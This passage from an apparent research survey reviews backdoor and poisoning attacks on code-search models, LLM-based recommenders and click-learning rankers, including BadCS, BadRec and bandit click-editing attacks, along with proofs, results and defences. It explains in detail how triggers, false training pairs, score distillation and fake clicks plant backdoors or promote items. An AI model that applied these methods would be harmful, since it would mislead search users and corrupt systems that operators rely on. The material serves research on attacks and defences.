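| data | CodeBERT | 48.6% | 27.7% | 16.4% |
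| data | CodeT5 | 46.7% | 31.0% | 8.3% |
| return | CodeBERT | 48.5% | 26.1% | 13.2% |
| return | CodeT5 | 48.2% | 23.8% | 8.4% |

CodeT5 is another language model pretrained on code. Sun and colleagues don't say whether either model processes the query and code together. Average MRR on clean data fell slightly, from 0.928 to 0.923. The attack also worked on Java functions and on a model that represents code as a graph.

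The CodeBERT figures for the suffix come from the best of five triggers for each word. The average position over all fifteen triggers was 17.9%. The comparison with logging code is also uncertain for the word "data". Sun and colleagues measured 27.7% for the older attack on CodeBERT, but Wan and colleagues had reported 13.8%, which is better than the suffix achieved.

A position of 10% is still only about 100th place in a list of 1,000, and on average only 1.6% of functions moved from the middle into the top five. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which the function started in 11th place, just below what a user would normally see. The suffix lifted 78.8% of these functions into the top ten and 40.1% into the top five, compared with 64.9% and 20.8% for logging code. The example with "URI" belongs to this second test.

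### False pairs and control over training

Both attacks so far are clean-label poisoning, because every poisoned function keeps its own description. Clean-label poisoning was weak in the two-weight ranker, and *BadCS* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) identifies the same problem in code search. If the query and the function share words such as "string" and "number", the model can match them on those words without using the trigger.

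To fix this, they create false pairs. They select a varied set of queries, match each one with the function least similar to it, and then insert a keyword into the query and a trigger into the function. The keyword and trigger are then almost the only link between the query and the function.

The second part of BadCS requires control over training. The attacker trains a clean model, then trains the backdoored model to reproduce the clean model's scores, a technique called knowledge distillation. For queries with the keyword, the attacker replaces the clean score of every function that contains the trigger with 1.5 times the highest score on the list. If the clean model scores three functions 6, 4 and 1 and the last contains the trigger, the backdoored model learns to score them 6, 4 and 9.

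Qi and colleagues tested four models, all with separate encoders, on about 252,000 Python and 165,000 Java training functions, and poisoned 10% of the training examples. They placed the trigger in the function ranked 500th. These are the Python results with logging code as the trigger:

| Model | Top 5, correct pairs | Top 5, BadCS | MRR, clean model → BadCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN | 0.04% | 99.7% | 0.590 → 0.599 |
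| Transformer | 0.02% | 100% | 0.654 → 0.655 |
| CodeBERT | 4.1% | 97.8% | 0.845 → 0.849 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 9.2% | 92.3% | 0.857 → 0.862 |

GraphCodeBERT also uses information about how data moves through a function. With correct pairs, the pretrained models were easier to attack than the BiRNN. Wan and colleagues found the reverse, so pretraining does not reliably protect a model.

Qi and colleagues also tested each part of the attack alone on the BiRNN and the Transformer, though not on the two pretrained models, and either part was enough for the attack to work. On the Python data, distillation with correct pairs moved 100% of functions into the top five in both models. False pairs without distillation moved 92.9% into the top five in the BiRNN and nearly 100% in the Transformer. Adding false pairs to distillation helped more at low poisoning rates. With 1% of the Java training examples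 poisoned, distillation alone succeeded for 85.9% of functions and the two parts together for 98.1%. An attacker who only supplies data could still use false pairs, but an auditor who read them would see that they make no sense.

Distillation also protects the model's ordinary ranking quality. False pairs alone lowered the BiRNN's MRR from the clean model's 0.590 to 0.581, but adding distillation raised it above 0.590. The clean model was trained without a teacher, so the gain doesn't come from the backdoor. An operator comparing the two models' scores on clean queries would still pick the backdoored one.

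### Detecting poisoned functions

All three groups tested spectral signatures, a method that searches the model's internal representations for outliers. If R(x) is the representation of training example x, R̄ the average, and v the direction in which the representations vary most, the outlier score is

((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

The defender deletes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as he believes the attacker poisoned. Wan and colleagues caught 26.7% of the poisoned functions in their test of the BiRNN with fixed logging lines, and between 3% and 10% in their other five tests. They also wrongly flagged 5% to 9% of clean functions. Random selection would flag poisoned and clean functions equally often, so the method did little better than guessing in those five tests. Its best result against BadCS was 28.9%.

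Sun and colleagues also tried activation clustering, which divides the representations into two groups and treats one as poisoned. In all eight tests with name suffixes, it flagged a larger share of clean functions than of poisoned ones. With CodeBERT and "file", for example, it flagged 27.4% of the clean functions and 16.6% of the poisoned ones.

Qi and colleagues had more success with a method that masks each token in turn and measures how much the representation changes. With the single-token trigger "function_1", used as the function name, the method flagged 71% to 100% of poisoned functions and fewer than 3% of clean ones. It found none of the logging triggers in the two pretrained models, probably because masking one token leaves the rest of the trigger in place. The detection rates are all multiples of 1/14 for Python and 1/10 for Java, so these tests may have involved very few poisoned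 functions.

People showed the opposite pattern. Sun and colleagues taught six computer science students about backdoors in images or text, then gave them 100 functions for each attack, 25 of which contained a trigger. By majority vote, the students identified 92% to 100% of the functions with logging code but only 32% to 40% of those with a suffix.

### Triggers in product titles

Some recommenders are language models that receive a person's history and a pool of items in one prompt and predict which item the person will like next. Ning, Fan and Li (2025) attacked two of them, LLaRA and TALLRec, in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*. LLaRA chooses from the whole pool, much like a listwise reranker, while TALLRec answers yes or no for each item, like a pointwise reranker.

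The BadRec attack adds a trigger such as "5v" to the titles of a few items, so that "Camera" becomes "Camera_5v". The attacker then creates fake users with random or copied histories, each of whom chooses an item with the trigger. The choices are unrelated to the histories, so only the trigger predicts them, as with the false pairs in BadCS. But an auditor can't show that these choices are wrong, because nobody can prove that a user didn't want a particular item.

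Ning and colleagues poisoned 1% of LLaRA's training examples, then added the trigger to a randomly chosen item in each test pool. They counted the attack as a success if the model recommended that item. The success rate ranged from 95.7% to 100% across music, film and game data and three trigger lengths. A clean model given the same triggers recommended the item in at most 7.4% of trials. The poisoned model's accuracy without the trigger stayed about the same or rose. In the code search studies, poisoning at five to twelve times the rate used on LLaRA usually had a much smaller effect when the pairs were correct and the attacker didn't control training.

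Ning and colleagues then tried eight defences. The attack succeeded in 99.2% of trials on the music data with a short trigger at the end of the title. The word filter ONION lowered this only to 91.0%. Rewriting every title with a language model lowered it to 4.5%, but the recommender's accuracy also fell, from 50% to 30%. Their own defence, P-Scanner, is a language model trained to recognise artificial triggers in titles. It stopped the attack completely in this test and left accuracy at 41%. It did less well against triggers made of whole words, with between 15% and 52% of attacks still succeeding.

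Another defence, STRIP, changes the user's history and checks whether the recommendation stays the same, since an item recommended for every history probably contains a trigger. A search operator could adapt this by pairing a top passage with unrelated queries and checking whether it still ranks highly. However, between 46% and 85% of attacks with short triggers still worked against STRIP, and a search version would miss a backdoor that also requires a particular word in the query.

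### Promotion with ten fake users

Older recommenders ignore titles and learn only from which items the same people choose. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) promoted items in three such systems while controlling at most 0.1% of users. Their method relies on a second item that is easier to promote to the intended audience. They call this the trigger item, but "bridge item" is clearer here because the product links two sets of customers.

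Suppose an attacker wants to sell an obscure book to readers of crime fiction. His fake users buy both that book and a crime novel those readers are likely to want. The recommender learns to associate the two and offers the obscure book to people who like the novel. To choose a linking item like this novel, Mao and colleagues trained a substitute recommender on part of the data and looked for the item whose promotion made the fastest progress in one optimisation step. They then used the same substitute to adjust the fake users' other purchases.

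On Amazon book data, ten fake users raised the share of targeted readers who saw the promoted book in their top 20 recommendations from zero to 1.14%. A direct attack with the same number of fake users left the share at zero. The reported percentages for this dataset are all multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests that 1.14% is about 12 people, or roughly one per fake user. When Mao and colleagues chose the audience at random instead of by shared taste, the share fell to 0.40%.

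One existing detector never scored an AUC above 0.22 against the attack, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so it rated most fake users as less suspicious than real ones. A defender who noticed this could reverse the ratings and score at least 0.78. A simpler detector, which looked for unusual pairs of items, scored 0.72. Its score fell to 0.61 when only 30% of the fake users bought both items, but the attack also became weaker. Mao and colleagues present this as a trade-off between strength and detectability, and don't claim the attack is undetectable. They didn't test the defences that real platforms use against fake accounts.

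This result applies less to text rerankers than the others do. A cross-encoder scores a passage by its words, so a bridge item would help only if the ranker also used records of which results the same people chose.

### From functions and titles to passages

Models of very different designs learned to respond to a trigger while ranking ordinary items about as well as before. This is the finding most likely to carry over to other ranking systems, and the success rates are less likely to. The results on LLaRA are the best evidence for rerankers, because LLaRA certainly reads the candidates together.

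In all the backdoor tests, the attacker's item was already on the list that the model ranked. In a retrieval pipeline, a passage must first get through a retriever that has no backdoor. Qi and colleagues started from 500th place, but a pipeline that reranks 150 candidates would have dropped an item at that position. The test that started from 11th place is a better guide to how the attack would work in such a pipeline, because a misleading passage on the right topic could reach that position without a backdoor.

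Passages are also much longer than titles, so "5v" makes up a much smaller share of a passage of several hundred tokens than of a short product title. The BERT experiment suggests that one trigger token can still be enough in an MS MARCO passage. In longer documents, the trigger's position would matter, since a BERT reranker that reads only the first 512 tokens would never process a trigger near the end.

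A trigger is probably harder to hide in prose. Programmers are used to odd names, and shoppers may take "5v" for a model number, but a stray "sh" in an article about aspirin looks like a mistake. An attacker could copy Sun and colleagues' approach by using an ordinary word that is common in answers to one kind of query and rare elsewhere. Legitimate passages would contain that word too, so the backdoor would also raise competitors' passages in the ranking.

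The largest difference is in access to the training data. A programmer who publishes a function also writes its description, so he supplies both the query and the label. In MS MARCO, annotators decide which passages are relevant, so an attacker who only writes passages can't create false pairs. A ranker trained on clicks is more like BadRec's recommenders. A seller could put a trigger in his own product pages and have fake users click on them. The clicks would have the effect of false labels, but an auditor couldn't prove any of them wrong. None of these studies tested that combination on a search engine.

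## Mathematical results on poisoning rankers that learn from clicks

The experiments described so far tested attacks on particular models and datasets. For rankers that update their ordering after every search, researchers have also proved how many false clicks an attacker needs and how much damage a given number can do. These proofs hold for any dataset that meets their assumptions, so their usefulness depends on those assumptions, especially the ones about what the attacker can do to the click record.

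### Ranking as a bandit problem

The proofs treat ranking as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to try slot machines with unknown payout rates to find the best one, but loses money by playing the bad ones. In ranking, L items take the place of the machines. In each of T rounds, the ranker shows one user an ordered list of K items and records the clicks. It chooses the list using only how often it has shown each item and how often people clicked on it, not the item's text. Since an item's click rate depends on the query, T counts searches for a single query, not all of a search engine's traffic.

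A common method gives each item an upper confidence bound (UCB), roughly the highest click rate that the item could plausibly have. In the version that Zuo and colleagues attack, an item that the ranker has shown N times by round t has the index

observed click rate + 1.5 × √(log t / N)

with natural logarithms. In round 1,000, an item with 20 clicks in 100 showings has an index of 0.2 + 0.39 = 0.59. An item with one click in ten showings has an index of 0.1 + 1.25 = 1.35, so the ranker prefers it, because it may still turn out to be good. The bonus shrinks as N grows, and the ranker gradually settles on the items with the highest click rates.

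A ranker's regret is the number of clicks it would have received by always showing the best list, minus the number it did receive while learning. For UCB algorithms, regret grows only in proportion to log T, so over a long run they show inferior items in a tiny share of rounds. This also helps an attacker, because once his item looks best, the ranker will show it nearly all the time.

Zuo and colleagues call an attack successful if the ranker shows the target item in T − o(T) of T rounds and the attacker changes only o(T) clicks, where o(T) is any quantity whose share of T shrinks towards zero as T grows. An attack that fails in 1,000 × log T rounds can meet this definition, although it would fail in 11.5% of the first 100,000 rounds. The share would drop to 0.16% after ten million rounds.

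### Deleting clicks on rivals

The simplest case is a ranker that shows one item at a time. In 2018 Kwang-Sung Jun and colleagues had published an attack on such bandits, and Zuo and colleagues start from its rule. Whenever the ranker shows a rival, the attacker lowers the recorded feedback until

rival's recorded rate ≤ target's observed rate − 2β − Δ₀

where β allows for chance in the estimates and Δ₀ is a margin that the attacker chooses. The ranker will now show the rival again only if the rival's bonus makes up for the margin, that is, if 1.5 × √(log t / N) is more than Δ₀. Rearranged, this says that N stays below 2.25 × log t / Δ₀². With a margin of 0.1, each rival gets at most about 2,600 showings in 100,000 rounds, and the target gets the rest.

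The rule assumes that the attacker can subtract any amount from the feedback, but a click is either 0 or 1. Suppose the rule allows the rival a click rate of 0.42, and the rival has just received its fifth click in ten showings. The attacker would need to remove 0.8 of a click, so he has to remove a whole one, which leaves four. The target then gets few clicks, which lowers the allowed rate to 0.30 before the rival is shown again. This time the user doesn't click on the rival. The rule now allows 3.3 clicks in eleven showings, but the record has four and there is no new click to delete. Jun and colleagues' proof requires the rule to hold in every round, so it fails in this case.

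Zuo and colleagues solve this with what they call conservative estimation, in which the attacker keeps using the last allowed rate he could enforce. In the example this is 0.42, which permits 4.62 clicks in eleven showings, so he does nothing. He switches to the newer rate once he can enforce it. They prove by induction that he never has to delete a click that doesn't exist.

Their theorem for this case says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the ranker shows the target in at least

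T − (L − 1) × (1 + 3 log T / Δ₀²)

rounds. The bracket is the largest number of showings that any rival can get, with 2.25 rounded up to 3. For 16 items and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives these guarantees:

| Rounds | Guaranteed showings of the target | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1,300 | 2.6% |
| 100,000 | 48,200 | 48% |
| 1,000,000 | 937,800 | 94% |
| 10,000,000 | 9,927,500 | 99.3% |

The logarithm of 100,000 is only 11.5, but the formula multiplies it by 300 for each of 15 rivals. Few queries are common enough to reach the lower rows of the table. The guarantee is a minimum, and an actual attack may do much better.

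The bound on deleted clicks has the same structure. It multiplies each rival's maximum number of showings by the clicks deleted per showing, which is roughly the rival's lead over the target plus Δ₀. If the rivals lead by 0.3 on average, the bound is about 20,700 deleted clicks in 100,000 rounds. The allowance for estimation error raises it to at least 32,600 if δ is 0.1. Under the theorem, the attacker may thus delete some 33,000 clicks for 48,000 guaranteed showings. Zuo and colleagues point out that nobody has proved a minimum for such attacks, so one that deletes fewer clicks may exist.

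The proof also seems to work only if users already click on the target fairly often, although the theorem doesn't include this condition. A rival's recorded rate can't go below zero, so if users click on the target 3% of the time, its lead over a rival can't exceed 0.03, however large a margin the attacker chooses. The ranker will keep testing that rival until the bonus falls below 0.03, which can take 2,500 × log T showings instead of 225 × log T.

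### From single items to ranked lists

In a list of eight items, at least seven are not the target, so an attacker who deleted the clicks on all non-target items would have to keep deleting indefinitely. In the attack by Zuo and colleagues, the attacker instead picks K − 1 companion items at random, where K is the length of the list, leaves their clicks alone, and pushes every other item below all the companions and the target. Once the ranker shows only this group, the attacker has almost nothing left to do.

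They first apply this to PBM-UCB, a ranker for the position-based click model that corrects its counts for how often users look at each position. The ranker includes the target in its list in at least

T − (L − K) × (1 + ε) log T / (2 κ² Δ₀²)

rounds, where κ is the probability that a user examines the last position and ε is a setting of the ranker. The ranker learns slowly about items that few users look at, so it takes longer to give up on them, and κ enters as a square. Take 16 items, lists of eight, 100,000 rounds, ε = 0.1 and a margin of 0.1. If every user looked at the whole list, the guarantee would be 94,900 rounds. If 30% reach the last position, it falls to 43,700, and if 10% do, nothing is left of it. A ranker that picked eight of the 16 items at random would include the target in 50,000 rounds.

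The cascade model assumes that users stop at the first click. If a user clicks on a rival in second place and the attacker erases that click, the ranker will infer that the user also rejected everything below the rival. The attacker therefore moves the click to the first companion or target further down the list, if there is one, and the ranker counts the rival and any items in between as rejected.

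The guarantee against CascadeUCB, the UCB algorithm for this model, is weaker. The ranker often lists an item without learning anything about it, because the user stopped earlier. Zuo and colleagues get around this by combining the algorithm's known limit on regret with the least regret that each wrong item must cause. Their expected number of rounds with the target in the list is at least

T − (L − K) × 12 log T / (p* Δ₀²)

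The paper defines p* as the product of the click rates of the K − 1 best items. The product of the probabilities of not clicking seems to be the right quantity, since a user reaches the last position only by passing over the others. The choice makes no difference in the example above, because even if p* were 1, its maximum, the formula would subtract 110,500 rounds from 100,000 and guarantee nothing.

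The last attack doesn't require knowing the ranker's algorithm. When a user clicks on an item outside the chosen group, the attacker deletes the click with some probability. If that rival item's true click rate were 0.5 and the target's 0.2, deleting 60% of the rival's clicks would make them equal. The attacker doesn't know the true rates, so he uses a high estimate for the rival and low estimates for the items in the group, which leaves the rival slightly behind. The theorem covers any ranker that shows inferior items in at most a constant times log T rounds. But that constant grows as the gap between items narrows, and this attack narrows the gap as the attacker's estimates improve.

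In simulations of 100,000 rounds, the attacks did better than the formulas guarantee. Zuo and colleagues first used artificial data with 16 items, random click rates and lists of eight. They then used 100 films, with lists of ten and click rates derived from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They compared their attack with two simpler ones. The first deleted every click on every item except the target, and it failed even though the number of deleted clicks kept growing with the number of rounds. The second chose companions and deleted every click on the remaining items, and it promoted the target about as well as their own attack did. Against PBM-UCB, their attack needed 50% fewer changes than the second on the artificial data and 40% fewer on MovieLens. Against CascadeUCB, it needed about 30% fewer on the artificial data and more than 50% fewer on MovieLens.

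### Changing the list that users see

Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models*, set the attacker a harder goal, which is to make the ranker put the target in first place, not just somewhere in the list, in T − o(T) rounds. Their results also cover a wide family of click models that includes the position-based and cascade models.

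Their more general attack changes the list before it reaches the user, without altering the clicks. The attacker first uploads 2K − 1 items, where K is the length of the list, that are less attractive than anything in the collection. For lists of three, these are two fillers, which the attacker wants ranked below the target, and three decoys that are even less attractive. If the ranker chooses item A, the target and item B, the user sees a decoy, the target and another decoy. Hardly anyone clicks on the decoys, so the ranker learns to rate A and B as unattractive. Every click is real and fits the way users behave, so a check of the click log would find nothing odd.

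Wang and colleagues prove that this attack works against any no-regret ranker, which they define as one that shows the single best list in all but o(T) rounds. The attacker has to alter at most K × R(T) / Δ_min clicks, where R(T) is the ranker's regret and Δ_min is the smallest loss from a wrong list. A ranker that learns faster can therefore be attacked with fewer altered clicks. In the cascade model, the order of the best K items doesn't affect the chance of a click, so low regret alone doesn't put the target first. They give a separate bound for CascadeUCB1 (also called CascadeUCB), and its constants are large too. With 50 items, lists of five and a lead of 0.5 for the target over every filler and decoy, the bound subtracts about 217,000 rounds when T is 100,000.

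This attacker needs a lot of access. Wang and colleagues suggest malware in a browser extension, which could replace results on the user's screen. But the proof requires the attacker to replace results in every round in which the ranker lists an unwanted item, so the malware would have to be on practically every user's device. The attacker also has to add documents to the collection, which makes the attack partly corpus poisoning.

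Their other attack, attack-then-quit, does edit clicks. For the first T₁ rounds, the attacker records a click on the target whenever it is in the list and erases all other clicks, then stops. The attack exploits rankers that make permanent decisions. BatchRank, for example, shows every item 16 × log T times, or 184 times when T is 100,000. If some items are then clearly better, it splits the collection into a better and a worse group and never ranks an item from the worse group above one from the better. After the attack, the better group contains only the target, which stays in first place permanently.

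For BatchRank, T₁ is 16 × L × log T. With 50 items, lists of five and 100,000 rounds in total, T₁ is about 9,200 rounds. The attacker changes at most 46,000 clicks in that time, and the target is always first afterwards. TopRank compares items in pairs and fixes the order of a pair once it has enough evidence. Its T₁ is about 3,500 rounds in the same setting. Wang and colleagues state that TopRank's T₁ grows in proportion to L/K, but for short lists their formula grows roughly with the square of L/K. With 500 items instead of 50, T₁ is 265,000 rounds.

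In simulations with 50 items and lists of five, both attacks put the target first in nearly all later rounds. The list attack sometimes took much longer. In the position-based model, it needed about 500 rounds to succeed against TopRank and about 60,000 against BatchRank. Wang and colleagues also tried two crude attacks on UCB rankers, each lasting 2,000 rounds. One erased all clicks on other items and the other added clicks to the target, but neither kept the target in first place.

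Attack-then-quit meets Wang and colleagues' definition of stealth, which requires only that the number of clicks in a round be possible under the click model. But thousands of searches in a row with clicks on only one result would be conspicuous.

### Attackers who can only add visits

Wang and colleagues connect click poisoning to click farms, businesses that hire people or run bots to click on chosen results. Click farms can inject clicks but can't edit real users' clicks, and the attacks on PBM-UCB and CascadeUCB both depend on erasing them. The theorems about those attacks therefore don't establish what a click farm could achieve.

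*Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) had already studied attackers without this power. In its model, fake users visit a shopping site and click on a product or on nothing, and the site can't tell them from real customers. The paper shows that a small number of them can permanently mislead UCB.

The proof uses two products. Every customer who looks at product 1 clicks on it, half of those who look at product 2 click on it, and nobody looks below first place. For the first 2 log² T rounds, all visitors are fake and click on nothing. For the next 2 log² T rounds, the fake users click on product 2 when it is first and ignore product 1. The fake users, about 530 of them when T is 100,000, then leave.

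By then the ranker has shown product 1 at least about 130 times without a single click. With the index used above, product 1's bonus is only 0.44 in round 100,000. Product 2 has a true click rate of 0.5, so its index stays higher, and the ranker never shows product 1 again. The ranker loses half a click in each remaining round, nearly 50,000 clicks in total.

This attack works only if the fake users ignore the rival. If they just clicked on product 2, the ranker would overrate it, keep showing it to real customers and soon correct the mistake. The ranker doesn't correct its rating of an underrated product this way, because it stops showing that product. That explains why adding clicks to the target failed in Wang and colleagues' simulations. Erasing the rivals' clicks for 2,000 rounds also failed there, probably because a list of five leaves four places where rivals can earn real clicks again,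 while the two-product example leaves none. The example also assumes that the first 530 visitors are all fake, which is conceivable for a new product or a rare query but not for a popular one.

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, drop the assumption that the fake users come first. They criticise other models, including that of the click-editing study, whose first author, Jinhang Zuo, is also an author of this paper. They argue that an attacker can't keep overwriting the feedback of thousands of real customers, but can open fake accounts and rate any item, including ones the system didn't recommend to him.

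The attack waits until the ranker has shown a rival log T / δ₀² times, where δ₀ sets the margin. It then adds enough fake records without a click to push the rival's average down to a benchmark safely below the target's. With N genuine showings, the number needed is

N × (rival's rate − benchmark) / benchmark

If a rival has 300 clicks in 500 showings and the benchmark is 0.4, an attacker must inject 250 records of showings without clicks, which lowers the rival's click rate to 300/750, or 0.4. An attacker who could edit existing records would instead delete 100 clicks. With a benchmark of 0.1, the attacker would need 2,500 injected records or 250 deletions. Injection therefore takes more records relative to deletion when the target is less popular.

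After the injection, UCB won't show the rival again before round exp(N × δ₀²), which is T or later if the attacker waited for log T / δ₀² showings. Zeng and colleagues also describe a slower version that adds at most a fixed number of records at a time, with pauses between additions, to avoid a sudden burst of bad feedback that could reveal the attack. In both versions, the number of fake records needed grows only with log T.

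The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet with real click rates. As stated, it requires the lowest possible feedback to be far below the target's average. With ten items, δ = 0.05 and δ₀ = 0.2, the target's click rate would have to be above 5.7, which is impossible because a click rate cannot exceed 1. Zeng and colleagues say that a weaker condition at the moment of injection is enough, but even this requires the target's rate to exceed 1.5 × δ₀, or 0.3. A smaller δ₀ allows less popular targets but makes the attacker wait longer. With δ₀ = 0.02 and T = 1,000,000, the attacker has to wait until each rival has been shown about 34,500 times.

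Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on ten films from MovieLens, with the least popular one as the target. Over a million rounds, the ranker chose the target 99.68% of the time. The attack waits for 346 showings of each of the other nine films, and these account for nearly all the rest. When the same fake records arrived at random times, the ranker chose the target 0.02% of the time. Timing matters because each genuine showing raises the number of fake records needed to outweigh the genuine data.

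This ranker shows one item at a time and has no defence against fraud. In a ranked list, a demoted rival may still appear in fifth place and collect real clicks. Zeng and colleagues note that genuine feedback from outside the ranker's own choices dilutes the fake records. If that genuine feedback keeps arriving at a steady rate, the amount of fake feedback the attack needs may grow in proportion to T. A fake searcher also has less freedom than a fake reviewer, because he can ignore a rival only when the ranker shows it. No theorem here covers an attacker who only adds searches and clicks to an established ranked list.

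### Rankers with a proven limit on the damage

Golrezaei and colleagues also designed two rankers that withstand fake users. Fake-Aware Ranking (FAR) is for a site that knows an upper limit F on their number, perhaps from past data. It decides that product j is better than product i only when

r_i + √(log(2nT/δ) / η_i) + F/η_i ≤ r_j − √(log(2nT/δ) / η_j) − F/η_j

where n is the number of products, r is a product's observed click rate and η is the number of customers known to have looked at it. The square roots allow for chance, as in UCB. The added term F/η is the most that F fake users could have shifted the rate. With 100 fake users, it is 0.1 after 1,000 customers and 0.01 after 10,000. If FAR can't yet decide between two products, it favours the one that fewer people have looked at, so an underrated product gets another chance.

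The theorem limits FAR's regret to

F + 1 + the sum over all pairs of max(128 log(√2 nT) / Δ, 8F)

where Δ is the difference between the click rates of the pair. In the two-product attack with 530 fake users and 100,000 rounds, the limit is about 4,800 lost clicks, a tenth of what UCB loses. The introduction of the paper gives the limit as O(log T + F), which hides the number of pairs. Fifty products form 1,225 pairs, and with 530 fake users the formula then exceeds five million lost clicks. It says nothing useful about a query with fewer searches than that.

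If the site doesn't know F, it can use Fake-Oblivious Ranking with Cross-Learning (FORC). This runs about log₂ T learners and picks one at random in each round, each about half as often as the one before. The tenth learner handles roughly one round in 1,000, so it would receive on average about 0.5 of 530 fake users. This makes its decisions reliable but slow. The faster learners adopt its decisions about which product is better, and they pass some of their customer data up to it. FORC's regret is at most O(F log T). In simulations on artificial data, it did better than FAR even though it wasn't given F.

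Both rankers require data on where each customer stopped looking. Golrezaei and colleagues consider this requirement realistic on small screens, where people must swipe to see more products.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, prove similar limits against an attacker who edits clicks. As in the attacks of Zuo and colleagues, the attacker sees the list and the user's response before deciding what to change. The corruption level C is the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any item's feedback in that round, so each round adds at most 1 however many clicks the attacker alters. The limits also apply to click farms, because a fake visit can be treated as a real visit with altered feedback.

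When C is known, their ranker, CascadeRKC, runs a fast learner and a slow one. The slow learner handles each round with probability 1/C, so it receives about one corrupted round on average. It also needs stronger evidence to rule out an item, and the fast learner drops any item the slow one rules out. A second version, CascadeRAC, does not need to know C and runs about log T learners, much like FORC. For both, regret grows with log T when there is no attack and rises in proportion to C when there is one. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) describes a newer ranker for the cascade model, M²UCB-V, and reports that it has optimal regret on clean clicks and remains robust to corrupted ones.

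Under these limits, an attacker who wants lasting control of such a ranker has to corrupt a fixed share of all searches. The editing attacks succeed against ordinary UCB with a number of changes that grows only with log T. Against a ranker whose regret rises in proportion to C, that many changes can spoil only a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero as T grows.

A click farm that keeps working may add fake visits as T grows, which weakens the guarantees too. If one visit in ten is fake, F is T/10, and F log T exceeds T after about 22,000 rounds. From then on, FORC's limit no longer rules out the ranker losing every click. Even for two products, FAR's limit would be at least 90% of T.

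## Simulations of fraudulent clicks in search logs and federated learning

The rankers in those proofs only count clicks. Many other rankers use clicks on thousands of queries to learn how much weight to give features such as the number of query words in a page's title. A false click on one query can then affect the results for every other query, but honest clicks on those other queries also counteract it. Researchers have studied such rankers in simulations, where they decide how users click and can add any number of false clicks.

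### Honest mistakes

Careless users produce wrong training data. Radlinski and Joachims (2005), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback*, tested how much carelessness their search engine, Osmot, could tolerate. Osmot treats a clicked result as better than the results above it that the user skipped. If the user then rewords the query and clicks on a new result, Osmot also treats that result as better than the ones the user skipped in the earlier list.

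The documents and users were artificial. Each simulated user reads down the list, estimates how relevant each result is from its summary, and clicks if the estimate is high enough. Poor results use up the user's patience. Radlinski and Joachims varied the error in the estimates and counted how many of the resulting preferences contradicted the true relevance of the documents. At their four noise levels, 5%, 11%, 18% and 48% of the preferences were wrong. The 11% level is probably close to real life, since five human judges who compared real search results disagreed about 14% of the time.

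Osmot first learned from 4,000 simulated users, then collected new clicks on the improved lists and learned again. At the start, the best document in the top five had an average relevance of about 75%. This figure rose less when there was more noise, but it rose at every noise level, even when 48% of the preferences were wrong and users were practically ignoring the summaries. Radlinski and Joachims explain that these users still started at the top and stopped once they had opened a fully relevant page, which left a slight tendency in the right direction. They add that their simulation setup may account for part of this effect.

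### Random errors and coordinated clicks

A ranker can tolerate so many random errors because they mostly cancel out. Suppose users express n preferences between two results, and each preference is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The correct preferences outnumber the wrong ones by n × (1 − 2e) on average. With 10,000 preferences and an error rate of 48%, the expected lead is 400, and chance typically moves it by about 100, so the better result almost always wins. With 100 preferences, the expected lead is only 4 and chance typically moves it by about 10, so the outcome is close to a coin toss.

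An attacker's false clicks all favor the same result, so they don't cancel out as more are collected. If 100 honest preferences between two results have an error rate of 11%, the better result leads by 78. An attacker can reverse the order by adding 79 false preferences. In a log of a million preferences, these would raise the overall error rate from 11% to 11.007%. A test that varies the overall error rate therefore gives little information about an attack on one result.

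Osmot's design would make such an attack easier. It has a separate weight for each combination of a query word and a document, so it can learn that people who type "aspirin" want one particular page. False clicks on that page would train the same weight, and honest clicks on queries without the word "aspirin" would not change it. Radlinski and Joachims did not simulate this.

Correcting for position bias doesn't remove the problem of fraudulent clicks. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the usual corrections assume that every clicked document is relevant, an assumption that would help a click farm. *Investigating the Robustness of Counterfactual Learning to Rank Models* (2024) found in simulations that, even with honest clicks, these corrections often fail to improve on plain click data when the ranker that produced the log was already strong and the log covers few search sessions.

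### Fraudulent clicks in a commercial log

Dou, Song and colleagues (2008), in *Are Click-through Data Adequate for Learning Web Search Rankings?*, added fraudulent clicks to a real log. The log held 46 days of clicks from a commercial search engine and covered 10,000 training queries, with about 58 documents per query. Users had clicked on an average of seven documents per query. For every two documents with different click totals, they labeled the one with more clicks as better, even if the difference was a single click. They used the resulting 4.9 million or so pairs to train a small neural network that scores documents on hundreds of numerical features.

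The attack picked queries at random, picked between one and five unclicked documents for each, and set each document's click count to 100,000,000. The method depends only on which document has more clicks, so a count one higher than the most popular document's would have had the same effect.

They measured the damage with NDCG@5, which compares the top five results with the best possible order:

NDCG@5 = M × the sum over positions j = 1 to 5 of (2^r(j) − 1) / log(1 + j)

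Here r(j) is the grade from 0 to 4 that human raters gave to the document in position j, and M scales the score so that a perfect order gets 1. A document with grade 4 contributes five times as much as one with grade 2 in the same position. A document in second place contributes 63% of what it would in first.

With one fraudulent document in each of 5,000 queries, NDCG@5 fell by 0.005. Scores in these experiments were between 0.6 and 0.7, so the loss was less than 1%. The poisoned ranker still did better than one trained on human ratings. With five fraudulent documents per query, the two rankers performed about equally as long as the attack covered fewer than 1,500 queries.

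The attack affected half of all training queries, but only between 5% and 6% of the training pairs were false. Each fraudulent document beats about 57 others, so 5,000 of them create about 285,000 false pairs. The fraudulent documents were also chosen at random and had no particular feature in common, so one false pair might train the network to favour long pages and the next to favour short ones. Dou and colleagues did not test an attack in which all the fraudulent pages share an unusual feature, which could push one weight in the same direction every time, much as the token "cf" did in the backdoor experiments.

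They also tested the ranker on 1,000 other queries without added fraud. The result therefore shows that the ranker stayed useful for queries that weren't attacked, but it doesn't show where the fraudulent pages ranked for the queries that were. The average also doesn't show how the loss was spread across the test queries. A drop of 0.005 could mean that every query got very slightly worse, or that one query in a hundred lost 0.5.

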